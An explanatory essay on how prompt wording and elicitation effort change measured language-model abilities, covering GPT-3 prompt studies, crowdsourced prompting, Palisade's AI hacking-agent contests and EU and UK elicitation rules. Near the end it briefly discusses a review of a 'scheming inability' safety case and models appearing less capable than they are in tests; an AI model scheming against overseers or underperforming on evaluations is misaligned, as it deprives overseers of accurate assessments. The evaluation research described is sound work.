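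Rewording a prompt can produce a correct answer by luck, even when the new wording doesn't hint at the answer. If a model is only guessing at a yes-or-no question, each wording has a 50% chance of getting the right answer. After five independent tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

Larger tests reduce this problem without removing it. Suppose someone tries m worthless prompts on n yes-or-no items and reports the best score. If the prompts' guesses are independent, the expected best score is roughly

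50% + z × 50% / √n

where z is the average size of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 when m is 20. With 100 items, the best of 20 worthless prompts should therefore score about 59%. The chance that at least one reaches 60% is 44%.

| Worthless prompts tried | Expected best, 100 items | Expected best, 638 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.3% |
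| 20 | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 55.0% |

The last column uses the size of the Word in Context development set. Brockman would have had to try an implausibly large number of worthless prompts for one to reach 69.3% on it by chance, so picking the best prompt can't explain his result, though it may have added a point or two. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another removes this effect, because a worthless prompt should fall back to 50% on the second set.

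### How much the choice of examples matters

Real prompts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-3 judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with four solved examples in the prompt. They kept the layout fixed and changed only the order of the examples. In one case, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples, reversing their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

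Zhao and colleagues got these figures from a smaller model in the API, though people often cite them as if they described davinci. The researchers assumed the smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters, but it probably had fewer. On the same reviews, davinci averaged 93.6% with four examples, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across different sets of examples. It was much less stable on CommitmentBank, a test of whether one text implies or contradicts another, where it averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

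Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to preferences for certain answers.

- GPT-3 favoured the label that occurred most often in the examples.
- It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one final negative one, the smaller model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- Words that are common in ordinary text had an advantage. On a set of 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

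To measure the bias of a prompt, they replaced the new review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty one:

score(label) = P(label | examples, review) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing 0.58 by 0.618 and 0.42 by 0.382 gives scores of about 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This calculation is close to the ratio OpenAI had used on some exam-style questions.

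The correction requires no labelled data, and it raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points. Davinci's zero-shot score on sorting news articles by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. The correction made little difference where davinci already did well, as on film reviews.

These results support Branwen's distrust of failures. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. GPT-3's probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones, but the usual 50% cutoff hid this. No cutoff would have helped on the parity test, because the probabilities gave no sign of separating odd from even.

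### Choosing a prompt without knowing the answers

Marcus and Davis's complaint that users can't tell in advance which wording will work can be tested. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that researchers who reported success from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to pick the prompt. They cited the GPT-3 paper as an example because Brown and colleagues had compared wordings on development sets. Perez and colleagues wanted to know what a person with only five labelled examples could achieve.

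The main test used a set of facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, with up to 16 possible prompts for each relation. The models tested included davinci, and there were two methods for choosing a prompt.

1. In cross-validation, they put four of the five examples in the prompt and measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer for the fifth. They repeated this with each example left out in turn and averaged the results over all 120 possible orders.
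2. In the minimum description length method, they measured the probability of each example's answer given only the examples before it. A prompt that made the whole series of answers more predictable got a better score.

Both methods helped only a little. The prompts they selected scored on average 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With davinci, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. About one time in 20, the selected prompt for davinci did around 40% worse than average. Using up to 40 examples on the smaller models did not consistently improve the results.

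Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated what language models could do from a few examples. They recommended that researchers report every prompt they tried and how they chose among them, and count any examples used in that choice as training data. Few API users reported this information. The advice matters less for judging whether davinci has an ability at all, since a prompt chosen with many labelled examples can still demonstrate the ability on new items.

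Sorensen and colleagues had more success without any labels for choosing. They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and ran each template on 500 items. Accuracy varied widely between templates on most of the datasets. They then picked the template with the highest mutual information between questions and answers:

I = H(average answer distribution) − average H(answer distribution for each question)

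H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose a template makes the model 90% confident of "yes" on half of the questions and 90% confident of "no" on the rest. The average distribution is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy for each question is about 0.47 bits. The difference, I, is about 0.53 bits. A template that gives 90% "yes" on every question scores 0, as does one that always gives 50:50. The measure therefore favours confident answers that depend on the question.

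On davinci, choosing the template with the highest mutual information closed 90% of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one, and selected the best template on three of the eight datasets. The method was much less dependable with smaller models, where higher mutual information sometimes went with lower accuracy. It also can't detect a model that is confidently wrong, because swapping every "yes" and "no" leaves mutual information unchanged. Someone still had to write the templates and check on a couple of examples that they gave sensible output.

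Perez and colleagues had five examples with answers, while Sorensen and colleagues had 500 questions without answers. A company with many unanswered questions could therefore often have picked a good prompt for davinci in advance, contrary to what Marcus and Davis had said. The method helps much less with a single question, such as the one about cranberry juice.

### Prompt sensitivity in later models

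Later models seem to depend less on wording for some tasks. Davis and Marcus found text-davinci-002 much less variable than the GPT-3 of 2020, even at temperature 0.7. They and Alexander separately gave it a story about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and the two completions began with almost the same 15 words. But in the later Word in Context tests, text-davinci-002's score still depended heavily on the layout of the examples, while the scores of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 hardly did.

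Formatting could still matter on other tasks, as commas did when GPT-4 added numbers. In the 2026 addition tests by Bie and colleagues, rewording the prompt did not help significantly, so the newer models probably didn't fail because of a few bad wordings. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code did help, and a tester who varied only the wording would have missed that.

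## What scattered users add to a developer's benchmark suite

OpenAI's researchers had a fixed set of tasks and usually tried a few wordings at most for each. API users chose their own tasks, collectively tried many more wordings and kept few records. People posted the prompts that seemed to work and others started from those, so their efforts worked as a kind of search, though nobody coordinated them. Such a search is more useful when people try different things and share what they find.

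### Where users shared prompts

Prompts circulated on Twitter, blogs, message boards and OpenAI's own forum, and in chat groups that outsiders could easily miss. Someone who wanted GPT-3 to write tweets asked where people discussed prompts in *I'm looking for examples of GPT-3 prompts to achieve certain effects*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. One reply linked to a list on GitHub, and another recommended the API users' group on Slack, a chat service. Replies disagreed about whether people without API access could join the Slack group. One said they could and included an invitation link the poster had found somewhere public. The other said they couldn't, and saw this as an advantage because it kept out people "punching in things to AI Dungeon". AI Dungeon players had their own group on Discord, another chat service.

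Keeping the two groups apart made some sense, because a tip from one might not help the other. Players often had to go through a few descriptive exchanges before the game would answer a question seriously, and these steps changed as Latitude changed the system. API users didn't need them.

Gwern Branwen collected many of the scattered results, with links, alongside Branwen's own fiction and verse. Reynolds and McDonell called this collection the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do. They thought there were too many other contributions to list, but credited Sabeti, Robertson and KaryoKleptid by name.

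Reynolds and McDonell also sorted the techniques by how a prompt specifies its task. A prompt can describe the task, demonstrate it with examples or use a "memetic proxy", their term for a familiar character or situation that implies the wanted behaviour. A prompt that tells GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes could produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. Reynolds and McDonell expected a conversation between a teacher and a student to be more reliable, because readers already know how such conversations go.

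In July 2020, KaryoKleptid posted arithmetic dialogues from the game AI Dungeon, using a trick that started among its players. By February 2021, only seven months later, Reynolds and McDonell had built on them in a paper.

Some details changed as people passed results on. Branwen gave Brockman's score on Word in Context as more than 70%, but Brockman's code had computed 69.3%. Branwen also wrote that the ten examples in OpenAI's translation format did badly because they looked like a narrative, but Reynolds and McDonell had offered that explanation for a single example in their own colon format. These errors are small, but anyone who relied on the collection would have repeated them.

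### A find on an obscure wiki

Brockman ran his Word in Context test at the beginning of August 2020 and posted the method in the linguistics section of a wiki of GPT prompts. OthersideAI, where he later worked, wrote that one of its developers had "posted on an obscure wiki" but "hadn't done a readable writeup". Brockman published a readable account on 28 February 2023, almost 31 months after the test.

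Branwen had publicly mentioned the result in the meantime, but Brockman still wrote in 2023 that people had thought davinci incapable of the task ever since OpenAI's paper. Sorensen and colleagues left no room for written definitions in their 2022 templates. They might have done the same if they had known about the wiki page, because they wanted one scoring method for every template. A reader who found only their paper and OpenAI's would have had good reason to think that davinci could not do the task.

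The write-up did not attract much attention either. OthersideAI's code had four GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, when an index of software projects last checked it in April 2025. By February 2023 the question was mostly of historical interest, because newer models did better on the test. A clear account would have been more useful in August 2020, when davinci was the best model most users could get and others were deciding what to try on it.

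### How many attempts it takes

Suppose each framing of a task has a probability p of working, and the framings succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n framings works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a prompt has a 2% chance of working, at least one of five attempts will work about 10% of the time, and at least one of 200 will work about 98% of the time. So a research team that tries five wordings will usually miss a working prompt that a few hundred users would probably find, even if the researchers are just as good at writing prompts.

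This calculation assumes that every task has some framings that work. The last column of the table is for the case where framings work 10% of the time on one task in five and never on the others, which keeps the average at 2%.

| Framings tried | 2% on every task | 10% on one task in five, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% |

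The two columns are very different after 200 attempts but nearly the same after five, so a small team can't tell from its own results which one applies. The last column fits cases where the model lacks the ability or where everyone's prompts share a flaw, such as demanding an immediate answer. The many failed attempts to get GPT-3 to rhyme look more like this column than the other.

Copying also reduces the number of independent attempts. If 200 users work from 20 prompts and change only minor details, their chance of success is closer to the 33% for 20 framings than to the 98% for 200. OpenAI's ready-made prompts, such as the one Kevin Lacker used for his nonsense questions, encouraged copying.

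But copying can also improve a search. A person who reuses a prompt on new material tests it again, and a discovery on one task can suggest what to try on the next. Once users knew that commas helped with sums, putting spaces between the letters of an anagram was an obvious next step, and probably had a much better than 2% chance of working.

False positives are harder to deal with. Suppose 200 people each try a different framing of a yes-or-no task. Four of the framings work and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the other 196 only produce guesses. Each person tries five questions and posts the prompt if all five answers are right. A working framing passes this test 59% of the time and a worthless one about 3% of the time, so on average

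- 4 × 0.59 ≈ 2.4 working framings get posted
- 196 × 0.031 ≈ 6.1 worthless framings get posted

More than two-thirds of the published successes would then be worthless, even though everyone reported honestly. A second test would remove nearly all of the worthless prompts. If someone tried each posted prompt on 50 new questions and required 35 right answers, a worthless prompt would pass about 0.3% of the time and a working one almost always. Brockman could run a test like this because others had already written and labelled the Word in Context items. Most users had no such questions for the tasks they cared about.

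### What users covered

Users tried more framings per task than OpenAI did. In the best-measured example, Brockman split the Word in Context task into three calls. Changing the procedure like this is a bigger step than rewording the prompt, and a team with dozens of other tasks to run is less likely to take it.

Users also tried tasks that no benchmark listed. Harley Turan, for example, got GPT-3 to match emoji with plausible colour codes, which hardly anyone would have thought to include in a test suite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of gap, for AI systems in general, as the relevant capabilities that nobody has assessed. It adds that a gap creates uncertainty but doesn't prove that a system has a dangerous ability. Users in 2020 filled in parts of the gap more or less at random, by trying what they found useful or funny.

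People also had to judge output that had no metric, as Sabeti did with his 20 story openings. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that language models might eventually take over some of this work. They had noticed that GPT-3 was much better at spotting bizarre passages than at avoiding them in its own writing, though they gave no figures. They also proposed text-based games as tests of whether a model could keep track of objects and people in an imaginary world. AI Dungeon players were already learning something about this through play, though they weren't scoring the model.

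Users kept working on failures that OpenAI had already published, such as arithmetic, where adding commas to the numbers improved GPT-3's results. A researcher can record a low score and move on to the next task, which is usually the right decision, but a hobbyist annoyed by the same score can spend a month trying to improve it. Nobody has counted how many users did this without finding anything.

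### What the suite supplies

OpenAI could not have given every task this much attention. Branwen, who thought many of the results in the GPT-3 paper were too low, acknowledged that researchers don't have time to fix the prompts for dozens of benchmark tasks one by one. If finding a prompt that works takes 50 attempts on average, 24 tasks would take 1,200 attempts. At half an hour per attempt, that is 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Branwen thought it would be easier to fine-tune the model on all the tasks together, which should do at least as well as good prompts. But that requires labelled examples and the ability to train the model.

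Benchmarks also record failures that people posting demonstrations had little reason to show. OpenAI's score on Word in Context, for example, includes every item that GPT-3 got wrong. Publishing that failure also gave users a target. Brockman took the task, the data and the score to beat from OpenAI's paper. In 2023 he wanted to look next at ANLI, another test on which GPT-3 had done badly, where the model must judge whether one statement follows from or contradicts another.

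Fixed items and scoring let developers compare models, but the choice of prompt can change the result. When OthersideAI ran its three Word in Context layouts on later models, claude-instant-v1, a small Anthropic model, scored 51% in plain text and 70% in JSON. The original davinci scored 60% and 57%. Because davinci led by nine points in plain text but trailed by 13 in JSON, a benchmark that used only one of these layouts would have given a clear but misleading ranking.

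Reynolds and McDonell's proposal to report scores both with and without unattempted items would catch some of these problems. If a model attempts a share a of the items and gets a share r of its attempts right, then

overall score = a × r

A score of 39%, like the one text-davinci-002 got in plain text, could mean that the model gave usable answers to 65% of the items and was right on 60% of those. It could also mean that the model answered every item and was usually wrong. These problems would need quite different fixes. Benchmark results have to include both the share of items with usable answers and the accuracy on those answers, since a model that attempts only the easy items can have high accuracy on them.

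The proposal doesn't help where the scoring forces an answer. On Word in Context, OpenAI took the more probable of the two answers, so every item counted as attempted. A model that had misunderstood the task could then score near 50%, and separate reporting would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

### Outside teams and in-house agents

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) compared outside teams directly with an in-house one. Their employer, the AI safety organization Palisade Research, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. In each challenge, contestants had to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text.

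Their reason for trying this was that earlier tests had badly underestimated some models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory error. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, later raised these to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. On a set of hacking puzzles called InterCode-CTF, published success rates had not exceeded 40% before a Palisade team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks' work. In both cases a single expert team made the improvement, so the results show the value of a second attempt, but not necessarily of a crowd.

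The first competition took place in March 2025, with 20 challenges, 48 hours to solve them and $7,500 in prize money. Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that Palisade's older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. A week later, some of the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 registered human teams.

| Agent | Entered by | Solved in first contest (of 20) | Solved in second contest (of 62) |
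|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code with a prompt for hacking puzzles | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Team from a leading AI lab | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 |

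Petrov and Volkov had expected the agents to do much worse, so they took the first result as evidence for the power of crowdsourcing. But Palisade's own second agent, an off-the-shelf coding program with a suitable prompt, solved as many challenges as the best outsider. They had expected less because they relied on React&Plan, and Palisade could have corrected that expectation without a crowd. Four agents also solved all but one challenge, so the contest was too easy to separate them.

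The second contest is better evidence that outside help is useful. CAI solved 20 challenges, and Palisade's best agent solved five. Petrov and Volkov explained that about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines, and that they had not designed Palisade's software for this. Such an oversight can affect every test a team runs, and another team may well not have made it. Still, the whole advantage came from one outside team, and a contest between complete agents measures software and engineering as well as prompts.

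More effort did not always produce a better score. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's had spent 17, but the two agents solved the same number of challenges in the first contest. Much of the 17 hours went into prompts that kept the model from guessing the hidden text, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools it could use more easily. This work resembled what GPT-3 users were doing with prompts in 2020.

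Palisade's best competitor, CAI, came from developers who volunteered without an invitation. Palisade approached 14 other groups, including nine start-ups that specialize in finding security flaws. Two accepted, and neither was a start-up. This favours open entry, but it also shows that an organizer can't rely on many people taking part. GPT-3 attracted thousands of people because it was new and fun to use, whereas a test of one obscure ability may attract nobody, even with a prize.

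Petrov and Volkov recommended regular "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting the best performance out of a model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), published two months before the API opened, had already urged developers to try paying the public to find bias and safety problems, and noted that bounties could cover other properties. But according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI found that the public's submissions to one contest contained few safety issues that its internal teams had not already noticed. A crowd may have less to add where specialists have already searched hard, but OpenAI's researchers had not done so for Word in Context.

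Whether or not the outsiders won, the human teams in Palisade's contests gave Petrov and Volkov a human standard for judging the AI scores. They estimated that the agents had an even chance of solving challenges that took a typical human participant about an hour. No GPT-3 user in 2020 had a comparison group of that size.

### What testers must do before reporting an inability

Some institutions now require testers to show that they tried to get a good result before they report a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute uses for its own tests. Researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix gross failures and try every prompt technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. GPT-3's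 users had no such record, and some must have repeatedly tried the same failing prompts.

The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. If that holds for a particular test, a careless prompt could make a model score like a much earlier one.

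The European Union has the most detailed requirements, in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The code covers large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it would not apply to a low score on Word in Context. Developers who sign it commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their tests. They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in use. The code also includes these conditions:

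- Testers need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
- They need engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.
- They must include open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that nobody has predicted.
- When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin for limits in its assessment, such as abilities that the tests failed to bring out.

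Under the code, a developer can avoid some duties, including independent outside evaluation, if it shows that a new model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or safer. Among other things, it must show that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. A badly chosen prompt could lower those scores and so help a model qualify for lighter testing. The code limits this danger by requiring the benchmarks to meet its elicitation standard and by excluding models with known differences that could materially increase the risk.

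Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. An example safety framework by METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, contains similar requirements, but it isn't independent support for them because METR based much of it on the code.

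Developers' reports on elicitation varied widely at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight of them had published for one model each. Anthropic reported rewriting prompts after analysing failures, and Google DeepMind reported allowing 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI listed several techniques but did not always specify which tests had used them. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". These five may have done elicitation without describing it, but a reader can't tell how much a low score from one of them means.

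A list of techniques doesn't settle that either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for elicitation because its framework mentioned prompts, fine-tuning and tools without showing that these would match a real attacker's efforts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar complaint about academic papers, arguing that a claim about a model's abilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers elicited them. By that standard, OpenAI's paper did fairly well, since it printed its prompts and gave users something specific to improve on.

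*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan before seeing the results and reporting the evaluation afterwards. Registration makes it harder to leave out failed runs or change the scoring later. Registration suits a final test better than the exploration GPT-3's users did, because they often didn't know what they were looking for until they found it.

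Even careful testing may not be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against the people in charge of it. The outside reviewers argued that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Users who copy one another's prompts create the same problem, since ten tests with a common flaw may provide little more evidence than one. The reviewers also argued that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a decision with very high stakes.

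Most people who experimented with GPT-3 in 2020 would not qualify as outside evaluators under the EU code, which requires significant expertise in the risk and experience of running evaluations. They could still contribute after a model's release, because the code's examples of monitoring include user feedback, community-run evaluations, public leaderboards, and watching forums and social media for patterns of use. Developers must consider these examples but can choose which to use.
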